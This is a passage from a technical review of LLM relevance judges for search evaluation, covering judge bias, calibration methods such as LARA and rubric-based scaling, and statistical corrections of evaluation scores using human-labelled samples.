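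Balog and colleagues found no general bias towards LLM-written text. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 4,000 passages, spread evenly over the four human grades, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judge both versions. The rewritten passages got slightly more low grades than the originals. Using rewritten text in the perfect ordering did not significantly change its score, which went from 0.883 to 0.868 in 2019 and from 0.818 to 0.825 in 2020. The experiment covers one rewriter and one judge from the same family, and it assumes that rewriting leaves relevance unchanged. Within those limits, it suggests that the favouritism concerns which passages a system selects rather than how they are written.

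### The case for replacement

The strongest reason to use LLM labels is that the alternative is usually a small number of human ones. At TREC 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues had UMBRELA's labels for 301 queries and fully manual labels for 27, and the two rankings of the runs on the shared 27 queries agreed closely overall. (Soboroff is a co-author of that study, despite having written *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* the same year.)

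A rough calculation shows how extra queries can offset a judge's bias. Suppose the difference between two systems' nDCG has a standard deviation of 0.20 across queries. The average difference then has a standard error of 0.20/√27, or 0.038, with 27 queries and 0.012 with 301. If the judge's errors favour one system by an amount b, the typical total error with 301 queries is √(0.012² + b²), which stays below 0.038 as long as b is less than about 0.037. A biased judge with many queries can therefore give a better estimate than a perfect assessor with few. However, nobody can tell how large b is from the model's labels alone. In Clarke and Dietz's simulation, the scores were more than 0.23 too high, but a comparison is affected only by how much this excess differs between systems.

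Faggioli and colleagues add that models don't get bored or tired and are likely to treat similar documents alike. Models can also read many languages, while organizers can rarely find assessors for more than a few. Cheap labels would also make more realistic tests affordable, such as search sessions in which the information need changes as the person learns. However, Balog and colleagues cite evidence that models can be inconsistent when they grade documents in batches, because earlier documents affect the grades of later ones.

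Annotators also disagree far more than the use of their labels as a gold standard suggests. In Parry and colleagues' regrading, annotators' labels had an overlap of 0.15, compared with 0.36 in Voorhees's older study, where assessors had full descriptions of the information need. Systems still ranked in much the same order under the new labels, with a tau of 0.897, but some fell considerably, particularly closed LLMs and models trained to imitate them. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on one popular collection have fitted systems to its assessors' opinions. If so, human labels have a circularity problem too, which worsens the longer researchers use a collection.

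Faggioli and colleagues point out that a human gold standard would make it impossible to detect a model that judged better than people, because its corrections of human mistakes would count as errors. Low agreement with human assessors therefore can't, by itself, show that a model is the worse judge.

### Labels that benchmarks miss or get wrong

The evidence against human labels is strongest for benchmarks with few of them. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, which proposes a way to score systems with LLM judgments, includes a human regrading of 2,268 documents from three groups of benchmarks. Cohere paid 46 contractors, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the subject, to do the grading. At least three of them graded each document, without seeing the existing labels or the names of the systems.

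The contractors rated 27.8% of the documents without a positive benchmark label as useful, and 37.5% of those with one as not useful. When a useful document and one that isn't useful are picked at random, the benchmark labels rank the useful one higher 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

These percentages don't apply to whole benchmarks. Every document was in the top five of at least one ranking model, and most came from queries on which one model did better under the benchmark labels and another did better under the LLM-based scores. Doubtful labels should be unusually common in such a sample. A random unlabeled document, by contrast, is almost certainly irrelevant.

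The percentages also do not apply to TREC's pooled judgments. On a sparse benchmark, a document usually has no positive label because nobody looked at it. The original MS MARCO data, for instance, has one judged passage per query. In a TREC pool, a grade of 0 means that an assessor read the passage and rejected it. The regrading is thus good evidence that LLM labels could improve sparse benchmarks, but it provides little evidence about whether they could replace NIST's assessors.

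However, pooled judgments cover less of what newer systems retrieve, because those systems find passages that the older ones didn't. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* reports that 8.9% of the top-ten results of zerank-2, a recent ranking model, had no NIST grade on the 2019 and 2020 tracks. For nine competitors that ranked above it on NIST's labels, the share was 3.7% to 5.4%.

The zerank models are an interesting test of circularity, because their developers trained them on the preferences of LLMs. The LLM-based scores put zerank-2 first of 18 systems in both years, while NIST's grades put it 14th in 2019 and ninth in 2020. This looks like an LLM judge rewarding a system for resembling it. But in 66 comparisons on other benchmarks where the LLM-based scores preferred a zerank model and the benchmark labels preferred its rival, the contractors sided with zerank 79% of the time. An LLM judge's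 preference for an LLM-trained system can simply be correct. (Cohere sells two of the rival models, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.)

The LLM-based scores also favoured the same model as NIST's grades in every pair where NIST's grades showed a significant difference between the two models. Of the 91 possible pairs among the fourteen models, there were 14 such pairs in 2019 and 37 in 2020. For the remaining pairs, NIST's grades can't show whether the LLM-based scores were right.

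### Where a model's label may be enough

Both sides of the dispute accept LLM labels for some purposes. Faggioli and colleagues suggest using them to evaluate early prototypes, and Balog and colleagues suggest using them to decide which versions of a system should get a human evaluation. A mistake at this stage wastes time or discards a good idea, but it doesn't put a false result into the literature.

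Soboroff allows LLM labels as noisy training data. This is safe only if the labels for the final test come from another source, since a system trained and tested on one judge's labels is close to system Z. Balog and colleagues worry about the long-term effects of such training and note that Thomas and colleagues acknowledge retraining parts of Bing on LLM labels. Soboroff also suggests having a model look for an assessor's mistakes, but not having it ask the assessor "Did you mean 'relevant' instead?", because people tend to trust computers too much.

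Fernandes and colleagues would also use LLM labels to rank systems when a specialized field can afford only one annotator. They recommend asking the model for a rationale before it gives a label, which made the system rankings more accurate but did not improve individual labels. Researchers should therefore test a judge on the task it will be used for, not only on label agreement.

LLM labels alone aren't enough to show that a new system beats the best existing ones, because they agree with people least in those comparisons and the leading systems increasingly contain LLMs themselves. LLM labels are also a poor basis for reporting a system's absolute quality, as the scores above 0.95 show.

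A permanent test collection is riskier still, because its makers can't know which systems people will test on it. Soboroff expects newer and better models to score worse than the old model that wrote the labels, because they would disagree with it more often. That will happen only if the improvements outweigh the judge's bias toward systems like itself, but the results would be wrong either way. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) proposes tests and guardrails for building reusable collections with some LLM labels.

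Balog and colleagues advise against using LLM labels only to fill gaps in human labels, even though LLM labels seem best suited to this use. Older systems would get most of their grades from strict human assessors, while a new system, with more ungraded results, would get more of its grades from an LLM that grades more leniently. The new system could then score higher without being any better. Having the same judge grade every system's results avoids this.

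Balog and colleagues also recommend combining judges from different model families and having people check a representative sample of the labels. Combining judges helps only if they make different mistakes. As Faggioli and colleagues note, many LLMs learn from very similar web text, so several may agree on a wrong label, and only the human check would reveal it.

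## Calibrating individual judgments against human labels

An overconfident judge can still be useful to a researcher who has some human labels. The researcher can use them to measure how often the judge is right at each level of confidence, then replace the judge's confidence score with that rate. The researcher can also use the labels to adjust the judge's cut-off between relevant and non-relevant, or add them to its prompt as examples. These methods need far fewer labels than a full test collection, but their success depends on which documents people label and how well they label them.

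### Ten labels with a confidence near 0.95

Suppose a judge labels ten passages with a confidence near 0.95, and a human assessor agrees with six of the labels.

| Judge's confidence | Right | Wrong | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 0.94 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |

The last column comes from temperature scaling, one of the simplest corrections:

corrected s = σ(logit(s) / T)

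Here s is the judge's confidence, logit(s) is ln(s/(1 − s)), and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result back into a probability. The researcher fits a single number, T, to the human labels. The logit of 0.95 is 2.94 and the logit of 0.60 is 0.41, so dividing by a T of about 7.3 turns 0.95 into 0.60.

The corrected confidences are much better calibrated. The Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.24, and a researcher with 1,000 more labels at the 0.95 level would now expect about 400 mistakes instead of 50. But the correction doesn't help identify which labels are wrong. All six labels that had a confidence of exactly 0.95 now have 0.60, including the two wrong ones. The order of the three levels hasn't changed either, so AUROC is still 0.5, as it would be after any strictly increasing correction.

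Separating the right labels from the wrong ones takes more information than one score. The random forest that Chen and colleagues trained could partly separate them because it had eleven grades and eleven confidence scores for each passage.

Ten labels also give only a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for six out of ten is about 0.31 to 0.83. That is enough to reject the judge's 0.95, but not to tell whether the right number is 0.5 or 0.7.

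### Moving the cut-off

A correction can do more when the score is the probability that a document is relevant. Suppose a judge labels every document scored above 0.50 as relevant, but only half of the documents it scores at 0.80 are relevant. The judge then labels many non-relevant documents as relevant. A correction lowers 0.80 to 0.50 and moves documents scored at 0.60 below the threshold, so their labels change to non-relevant. Many labels improve, although the order of the documents stays the same.

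Temperature scaling can't do this, because it always leaves 0.50 at 0.50. Platt scaling adds a second fitted number, b, that shifts all the scores:

corrected s = σ(a × logit(s) + b)

With a = 1 and b = −1.39, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.83, 0.80 becomes 0.50, and 0.60 becomes 0.27. Like a stricter prompt, this adjustment mainly helps a judge whose threshold for relevance is too low.

### How LARA chooses documents and corrects the rest

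LARA, a method from *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi et al., 2024), combines this kind of correction with a way of choosing which documents people should label. With yes-or-no labels, it works as follows.

1. An LLM judges every document in the pool once. Its probabilities for "yes" and "no", rescaled to add up to 1, give each document a raw score.
2. A program picks the document with the raw score closest to 0.5, and an assessor labels it.
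3. The program fits a logistic regression that predicts the human labels from the raw scores. This gives every document a corrected probability of relevance.
4. The program picks the unlabelled document whose corrected probability is closest to 0.5. The assessor labels it, and the program fits the regression again. This step repeats until the budget for human labels runs out.
5. The human labels stand. Every other document counts as relevant if its corrected probability is at least 0.5.

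A human label removes the most expected error when a document's true probability of relevance is near 0.5. If that probability is p, the more likely label is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), which is 0.1 when p is 0.9 and 0.5 when p is 0.5. A raw score can stand in for p only if it is calibrated. If half of the documents with a raw score of 0.80 are relevant, those are the ones people should label.

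Takehi and Sakai plotted reliability curves for the raw scores of Llama-3.1-70B on TREC-7, TREC-8, Robust04 and TREC-COVID. A reliability curve shows the share of documents that are relevant at each score, and a well-calibrated judge's curve follows the diagonal. They describe the match with the diagonal as "far from perfect alignment". They don't report a summary number such as the ECE, so it is hard to compare the size of the problem with results for other judges.

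The raw scores also come from running Llama at a temperature of 3, which Takehi and Sakai chose so that both "yes" and "no" would have a measurable probability. With only two possible answers, this temperature lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.73. The curves therefore don't show how well calibrated Llama would be at its normal temperature.

For collections with three grades, LARA picks the document with the smallest gap between its two most likely grades. This rule is less sound than the rule for two labels. Suppose one document has probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 for the three grades, and another has 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. LARA would pick the first, because its gap is 0.05 and the other's is 0.10. But the judge's best guess is wrong 50% of the time for the first document and 60% of the time for the second, so a human label on the second would remove more error.

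### What a small budget achieves

Takehi and Sakai simulated the assessor using each collection's existing labels. They gave each method a fraction of those labels, ranked the original TREC runs by MAP, and compared the result with the ranking from the full human labels. An earlier version of their paper gives the tau correlations between the two rankings for yes-or-no labels.

| Collection and method | 1/512 of labels | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
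|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-8, LLM labels only | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| TREC-8, top results of each run, people only | 0.547 | 0.657 | 0.790 | 0.913 | 0.970 |
| TREC-8, uncertain documents, no correction | 0.789 | 0.791 | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.912 |
| TREC-8, LARA | 0.845 | 0.875 | 0.889 | 0.925 | 0.977 |
| TREC-COVID, LLM labels only | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| TREC-COVID, top results of each run, people only | 0.571 | 0.633 | 0.800 | 0.913 | 0.941 |
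| TREC-COVID, uncertain documents, no correction | 0.874 | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.890 | 0.921 |
| TREC-COVID, LARA | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.952 |

The most striking result is at the smallest budget, 1/512 of TREC-8's 86,829 labels, or about 170. Replacing that many of Llama's labels with human ones raised tau only from 0.788 to 0.789. LARA used the same number of human labels and reached 0.845. Almost all of this gain must come from the corrected cut-off, which changed the labels of documents that no person had read.

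It is less clear how much the choice of documents contributes. Takehi and Sakai also tested choosing documents at random, but without the correction, and at small budgets this did about as well as choosing uncertain ones. They did not test random selection with the correction. If that combination came close to 0.845, researchers could have people label a random sample and skip the refitting after every label.

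LARA also does more to limit how far any single system drops in the ranking. With Llama's labels alone, one TREC-8 system fell 99 places out of 131, although tau for the whole ranking was fairly high. LARA's maximum drop was among the smallest at every budget on all four collections.

LARA's advantage shrinks when people can label more documents. With 1/8 of the labels, ordinary pooling was within 0.012 of LARA on both collections in the table. With half the labels, a method that sends people the documents most likely to be relevant reproduced the full TREC-8 ranking exactly, while LARA reached 0.977. On Robust04, the largest of the four collections with 311,392 labels, the methods that used an LLM were far ahead of the human-only methods when people could label only a small share of the documents.

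Takehi and Sakai repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. LARA still beat the human-only methods at low budgets, though it generally did worse than with the larger model. They also tested a version that finishes one group of topics before starting the next. This suits TREC better, where each assessor usually judges their own topics, because the assessors don't all have to work at the same time. Grouping the topics made almost no difference to the rankings, and giving every topic its own share of the budget was often slightly better.

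These results have two limits. First, all four collections date from 2020 or earlier, so Llama may have seen some of the labels in training. Second, LARA is designed to reduce the number of wrong labels, but some wrong labels affect a ranking of systems much more than others. A mistake on a document that half the runs placed first matters much more than a mistake on one that a single run placed 90th.

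### One scale for many queries

A judge that compares documents has a different calibration problem. Its scores rank passages for the same query but don't measure whether any of them is good, so the best of ten poor passages can get the same score as the best of ten excellent ones.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, the September 2026 paper with the regrading by 46 contractors, solves this with a method from educational testing. The judge, usually Qwen3.5-397B, reads the documents for a query in groups of ten and scores each document from −5 to 5. The method keeps only the score differences within each group and turns them into preferences. If one document scores 2 and another 1, the first is preferred with probability σ(2 − 1), or 0.73. A Bradley-Terry model then finds the scores, one per document, that best fit all these preferences.

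In a second round, the judge answers five yes-or-no questions about every document.

| Question | Difficulty (β) | Discrimination (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Is its topic clearly related to the need? | −2.57 | 1.17 |
| Does it contain specific, useful information? | −2.00 | 1.05 |
| Does it discuss the particular thing in the query? | −0.25 | 0.94 |
| Does it answer the main question directly? | 0.71 | 1.16 |
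| Does it treat the topic in depth? | 4.12 | 0.69 |

Item response theory treats the documents as pupils and the questions as an exam that they all sit. A document with calibrated score θ passes a question with probability

P(yes) = σ(γ(θ − β))

A document has a 50% chance of passing a question when its score equals the question's difficulty, and γ determines how steeply that chance rises with the score around that point. Because all queries share the same five questions, a score of 1 means the same chance of a direct answer on every query.

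The method then fits a line for each query, θ = τ × (Bradley-Terry score) + α, where τ is a scale factor unrelated to Kendall's tau. In this invented example, two queries have the same Bradley-Terry scores and a τ of 1. The judge answered "yes" often for the first query, which gets an α of 1, and rarely for the second, which gets an α of −3.

| Bradley-Terry score | θ, first query | Direct answer, first query | θ, second query | Direct answer, second query |
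|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 93% | −1 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 | 58% | −3 | 1% |
| −2 | −1 | 12% | −5 | 0.1% |

The best document for the second query ends up tied with the worst for the first. The order within each query doesn't change, because τ is always positive.

Calibration raised the Spearman correlation between a query's average score and its average contractor grade from 0.538 to 0.795. For individual documents pooled across all queries, the correlation rose from 0.641–0.693 to 0.753–0.830, depending on the group of benchmarks.

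This method estimates the line for each query and the difficulty of each question entirely from the judge's own answers. It uses the human grades only to test the result, not to fit the judge's confidence. If the judge treated every on-topic passage as a direct answer, the fit would build that mistake into the scale for all queries.

In practice, the mistake seems to have been modest. The method averages a document's chances of passing the five questions, giving more weight to questions that discriminate better. When it treated this average as the probability that a contractor would find the document useful, the ECE was 0.054. The fitted probabilities had an ECE of 0.017 against the judge's own yes-or-no answers, compared with 0.371 for the uncalibrated scores. The test against people was somewhat favourable, because the contractors answered questions that were deliberately similar to the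 judge's.

NIST's grades are a harder test because the assessors never saw those questions. Across all graded passages in each year, calibrated scores had a correlation with NIST grades of 0.649 for 2019 and 0.595 for 2020. Rearranging the method's scores within each query to match NIST's order would have raised these correlations only to 0.768 and 0.743. Much of the remaining disagreement is therefore in how scores compare across queries, which the calibration is supposed to correct.

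### Showing human labels to the judge

A researcher can also give a judge some human labels before it starts, instead of correcting its scores afterwards. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* tested this in November 2026 with judges that are short programs. Claude Opus 5.5 writes three programs for each query. Each program uses word patterns to decide whether a passage is on the subject, has some answer, has an exact answer, and is devoted to the query. A fixed formula turns these four decisions into a grade from 0 to 3, and the final label is the average of the three grades, rounded down.

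In the version with labels, the prompt to Opus also includes passages for the same query with their NIST grades, in equal numbers from each grade. Opus must turn these examples into general rules without referring to their exact wording. The table shows how well the programs then graded other passages, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, alpha is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, but it gives more weight to larger disagreements.

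| Labels per query | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.483 | 0.653 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.587 | 0.708 |
| 8 | 0.704 | 0.618 | 0.729 |
| 12 | 0.734 | 0.625 | 0.747 |
| 16 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.750 |

Sixteen labels raised alpha by 0.096 to 0.166, and the first four, one per grade, provided more than half of the gain. Most of the upward bias also disappeared. The programs' grades averaged 0.01 to 0.12 higher than NIST's without labels, and between 0.02 lower and 0.04 higher with 16.

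Conventional LLM judges also benefited from labels, but less consistently. Here Claude Sonnet 5.5 graded up to 100 passages per request.

| Collection | Programs, no labels | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet, no labels | Sonnet, 16 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Learning 2019 | 0.613 | 0.756 | 0.559 | 0.626 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 0.483 | 0.649 | 0.496 | 0.531 |
| Deep Learning 2021 | 0.653 | 0.750 | 0.635 | 0.713 |
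| Deep Learning 2022 | 0.549 | 0.702 | 0.542 | 0.591 |
| Deep Learning 2023 | 0.490 | 0.607 | 0.538 | 0.604 |
| Robust04 | 0.392 | 0.424 | 0.482 | 0.473 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.508 | 0.626 | 0.679 | 0.678 |

Many of the Sonnet figures come from single runs, and the study treats differences below 0.04 in comparisons with those runs as ties. Even so, Sonnet improved on most of the Deep Learning collections, but not on Robust04 or TREC-COVID. One likely reason is that topics in those two collections come with a description and a narrative. If labelled passages help mainly by showing how the assessor understood the query, they add less when the prompt already explains this. The documents in those two collections are also longer, and the prompts to Opus included only the first 1,200 characters of each labelled document, so the topic descriptions may not be the only cause.

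Sonnet still graded too high with the labels in its prompt. When it judged one passage at a time, its average grade on the 2021 collection was 0.34 above NIST's without labels and 0.25 above with 16 labels. When it graded lists, the excess with labels was 0.16, compared with 0.03 for the programs. The study suggests that the programs did better because they apply explicit rules the same way to every passage. Rounding down, which was not done to Sonnet's grades, probably helped as well. Before averaging and rounding, single programs written without labels were 0.27 too high on the 2021 passages.

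In a further test, Opus saw which of the 16 labelled passages its programs had got wrong and revised the programs. Their error rate on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but alpha on other passages changed by at most 0.006, so the revisions had fitted the examples without improving the programs more generally.

### Which documents people should label

Those 16 labels per query are hard to select in practice, because a researcher must already know the grades to pick four passages of each. The study acknowledges this and presents the results as a measure of how much labels can help.

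An assessor could instead label the passages with the highest BM25 scores. Three such labels changed alpha by between −0.001 and +0.031, too little to distinguish from no effect. Sixty-four raised it by 0.050 to 0.106, about half as much as 16 labels spread evenly over the grades.

A poor selection of labelled passages can make judgments worse. In one test on the 2020 collection, Opus received 64 labelled passages per query, of which fewer than five on average were relevant. Its programs marked about a quarter of the test passages as relevant, while NIST's assessors had marked half. Binary alpha fell from 0.50 without labels to between 0.33 and 0.38. Telling Opus that relevant passages were under-represented seemed to recover some of the loss, but the improvement was within the margin of error.

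Labels with the same imbalance worked well in a conventional classifier. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) trains a small model for each query on 64 to 256 human labels, about 94% of them non-relevant. Its released predictions for the 2020 passages have a binary alpha of 0.81 to 0.88, compared with 0.53 for GPT-4o with UMBRELA's prompt. Part of this lead comes from information about roughly how many passages are relevant to each query, a number that ranged from none to all. On the 28 queries with more than 50 relevant passages, the classifier trained on 64 labels had an alpha of 0.68. The program-judge study found that such classifiers, when trained on only 16 labels per query, agreed with NIST less than the study's own programs did.

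Evenly spread labels cause the opposite error in a classifier. On Robust04, assessors judged only 3.5% of the test documents relevant, but on average nine of the 16 labels per query were for relevant documents. A classifier fitted to these labels treats relevance as common and accepts far too many documents. If the labelled documents are a random sample within each grade, a researcher can correct for this by multiplying the odds:

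true odds = fitted odds × (odds of relevance in the pool / odds of relevance in the sample)

The odds of relevance are 0.035/0.965, or 0.036, in the pool and 9/7, or 1.29, in the sample. If the classifier gives a document a probability of 0.80, its fitted odds are 4. Correcting for the difference between the pool and the sample gives odds of 4 × 0.036/1.29, or about 0.11, which is a probability of 0.10. To make this correction, the researcher needs a random sample or a good guess to estimate the share of relevant documents in the pool.

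LARA avoids the problem because it chooses documents by their scores, not their grades. Among documents with a raw score of 0.7, the ones it sends to an assessor are no more likely to be relevant than the rest. However, most of its human labels are near the cut-off, so the fitted probabilities are well supported there. The probability for a document with a raw score of 0.99 depends on the shape of the logistic curve. This hardly affects the labels, but a researcher who wants to use the probabilities themselves should also have people label some documents with very high and very low scores.

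All these experiments take their human labels from finished collections. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) instead starts with only the ranked lists from the participating systems, as an organizer would have to, and divides the labelling between assessors and LLMs.

### Using a correction on another task

Calibration would need fewer human labels if a correction fitted on one collection also worked on others. In September 2026, Afrin and Shihab tested this with judges that state a probability that an answer is correct, on eight tasks including mathematics, summaries and computer code. In the main experiment, they fitted a correction for each of eight small open models on 24 answers from each task and applied it to the other seven tasks, for 448 transfers in total.

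The table gives the average change in Brier score from the judge's raw numbers, where a negative change is better, and how often the correction made the score worse.

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Worse than no correction |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from all the other tasks together | −0.163 | 17% |
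| Temperature scaling from 16 labels on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the target task were therefore more useful for calibration than larger numbers of labels from other tasks. Platt scaling did worse than temperature scaling because its second fitted parameter depends on how often the judge is right, which differs between tasks.

The best of these corrections lowered the judges' average Brier score from 0.414 to about 0.243. A judge that always gave a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25, so on average the correction mostly removed false certainty and left the judges with little useful confidence.

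Platt scaling fitted on one task and applied to another may do more harm to better judges. For four models with seven to nine billion parameters, whose raw scores were better, it worsened the Brier score in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new task improved it to 0.180 and never did harm. The trend is uncertain because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is only one model.

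A judge's probabilities can be right on one task and wrong on another even when its accuracy is the same on both, so comparing accuracy can't reliably detect a bad transfer. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a small example. On one task, the judge gives half the answers a probability of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and both match how often those answers are correct. On a second task, it gives the same scores, but the answers at 0.25 are correct 75% of the time and those at 0.75 are correct 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but every probability on the second is off by 0.5. Detecting this error requires labels from the second task.

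Better probabilities also don't guarantee better decisions. In one test, Afrin and Shihab accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.5 and assigned a fixed penalty for leaving it undecided. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below 0.5, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

None of these tasks involved relevance, but the program-judge study had a similar failure. The study rounded its programs' average grades down because single programs had graded too high on the 2019 to 2021 collections. On TREC-COVID, single programs graded too low, so rounding down gave an alpha of 0.508, compared with the 0.576 that ordinary rounding would have given. A few labels from TREC-COVID would have shown which way to round.

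Some parts of a calibration transfer across datasets. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, each of the five questions had a similar enough difficulty across datasets that difficulty values fitted on the other datasets predicted the judge's answers well on a new one. But the line for each query had to come from the judge's answers about that query's own documents.

### When the human labels are wrong

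Any correction fitted to human labels reproduces the errors in those labels. Suppose a judge gives 100 documents the same score, and 80 of them would be useful to the searcher. An assessor who makes random mistakes on 10% of the documents will label 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 74 of them relevant, so the corrected probability will be 0.74. An assessor who makes no random mistakes but is strict and rejects a quarter of the useful documents will label 60 relevant, so the corrected probability will be 0.60. Each probability predicts that assessor's labels well but is lower than the 0.80 probability that a document is useful.

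Takehi and Sakai treat every human label as correct. This assumption is stronger for LARA than for most methods, because LARA asks people to label the borderline documents, where a second assessor is most likely to disagree. A few random mistakes among 170 labels won't move the cut-off much, but a strict assessor will move it for every document the judge labels, including thousands the assessor never saw.

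Averaging several labels per document reduces random error. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, contractors graded documents from 0 to 4, and two contractors differed by at most one grade on 78% of documents. Even averages over at least three contractors correlated at only 0.773 with those of a second, independent panel. The judge's calibrated scores correlated at 0.792 with the first panel's averages, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

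LARA doesn't include a step for a second person to label documents. A researcher with a budget of 170 labels could have two people each label 85 documents from the same set. The resulting cut-off would be less precise, but the researcher could see how much it depends on who does the labeling.

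## Correcting evaluation results and stating their uncertainty

A researcher can correct a system's average score without knowing which labels are wrong. Suppose an LLM judge accepts 600 of 1,000 passages, and an assessor who relabels a random 100 of the 1,000 accepts ten fewer of those 100 than the judge did. The judge's total is then probably about 100 too high, so roughly 500 passages are relevant. Calibration methods such as LARA try to improve each label. Correcting only the average is easier, and the researcher can use the same human labels to estimate how uncertain the corrected average is.

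### Correcting a proportion

The simplest case is a proportion, such as the share of a system's results that are relevant. A yes-or-no judge has two error rates. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of relevant passages that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of non-relevant passages that it rejects. If the true share of relevant passages is θ, the judge accepts a share

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

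The first part is correct acceptances and the second is false ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula, which dates from 1978, to LLM judges. Their main example is a judge with a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.7. If it accepts 50% of the passages, the corrected share of relevant passages is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.2/0.6, or 33%. A direct count gives the same result. If 100 of 300 passages are relevant, the judge accepts 90 of those and 60 of the other 200, which makes 150, or 50% of the total.

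Although this judge is generous, it underrates systems when more than 75% of their passages are relevant, because its false rejections then outnumber its false acceptances. Its errors also shrink the differences between systems. If its error rates are the same for two systems whose true shares of relevant passages are 10 points apart, its figures for them will be only 6 points apart, because q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 0.6. If q₀ + q₁ were 1, the judge would accept relevant and non-relevant passages at the same rate, and no correction could recover the true share from its labels.

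### Uncertainty from the human sample

In practice, a researcher has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from a sample that a person has labelled, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected figure. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of passages the judge labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of relevant and non-relevant passages in the human sample. The table applies this to the example above, with 1,000 model labels and a human sample of 100 relevant and 100 non-relevant passages. The last row shows the result of using only 200 human labels on randomly chosen passages, with no model.

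| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | 50% | 47% to 53% |
| Corrected, treating q₁ and q₀ as exact | 33% | 28% to 38% |
| Corrected, with the uncertainty in q₁ and q₀ | 33% | 22% to 45% |
| 200 random human labels alone | 33% | 27% to 40% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it doesn't contain the right answer. More model labels would only narrow it further around the wrong figure. They would also do little to narrow the corrected interval, which would be 23% to 44% even with unlimited model labels, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

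In the last row, the human labels do better without the judge. Lee and colleagues calculated that if q₁ and q₀ are equal, both must be above about 0.85 for the correction to be worth using, even under the most favourable conditions. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Small relevance judges are well below this threshold. The error rates that Yu and colleagues published for Qwen-3-8B's yes-or-no labels on the passages of the 2019 Deep Learning Track imply a q₁ of about 0.78 and a q₀ of about 0.71.

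The intervals seem sound. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini on Chatbot Arena, Lee and colleagues estimated the win rates of six chatbots and used a random 10% of the human votes to correct the estimates. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar systems.

### Errors that differ between systems

A correction can make a comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between the systems. Suppose half of the results from each of two systems, X and Y, are relevant, and the judge accepts 90% of the relevant results from both. It rejects 70% of X's non-relevant results but only 50% of Y's, perhaps because Y uses an LLM to rank and makes some of the same mistakes as the judge.

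| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| True share of relevant results | 50% | 50% |
| Share the judge accepts | 60% | 70% |
| Corrected with pooled rates (q₁ = 0.9, q₀ = 0.6) | 40% | 60% |
| Corrected with each system's own rates | 50% | 50% |

The pooled correction doubles the false difference, from 10 points to 20. It assumes that the judge's errors have shrunk a real difference, so it enlarges any observed difference.

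A correction measured on one system can be far too small for another. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.*, scored several rankings with human labels and with labels from FLAN-UL2. On the Deep Learning Tracks, switching from human labels to the model's raised BM25's average DCG@10 from 8.25 to 12.93, and an LLM ranker's from 12.81 to 23.73. Subtracting BM25's excess of 4.68 from the LLM ranker's inflated score would give 19.05, more than a perfect ordering by human grade would score (19.00). The human sample therefore has to include results from every system in the comparison, and a system added later needs new human labels for the results it retrieves on the sampled queries.

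### Prediction-powered inference

The formula with q₁ and q₀ doesn't work for nDCG, which is not a simple proportion. The effect of a mistake on nDCG depends on both the grade and the rank, so a single pair of error rates can't describe these mistakes.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a general statistical method from 2023, avoids the problem by working with whole queries. Each query has one nDCG from the model's labels. A random sample of queries also has one from human labels. The corrected average is

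(model's average over all queries) + (average of human score minus model score over the sample)

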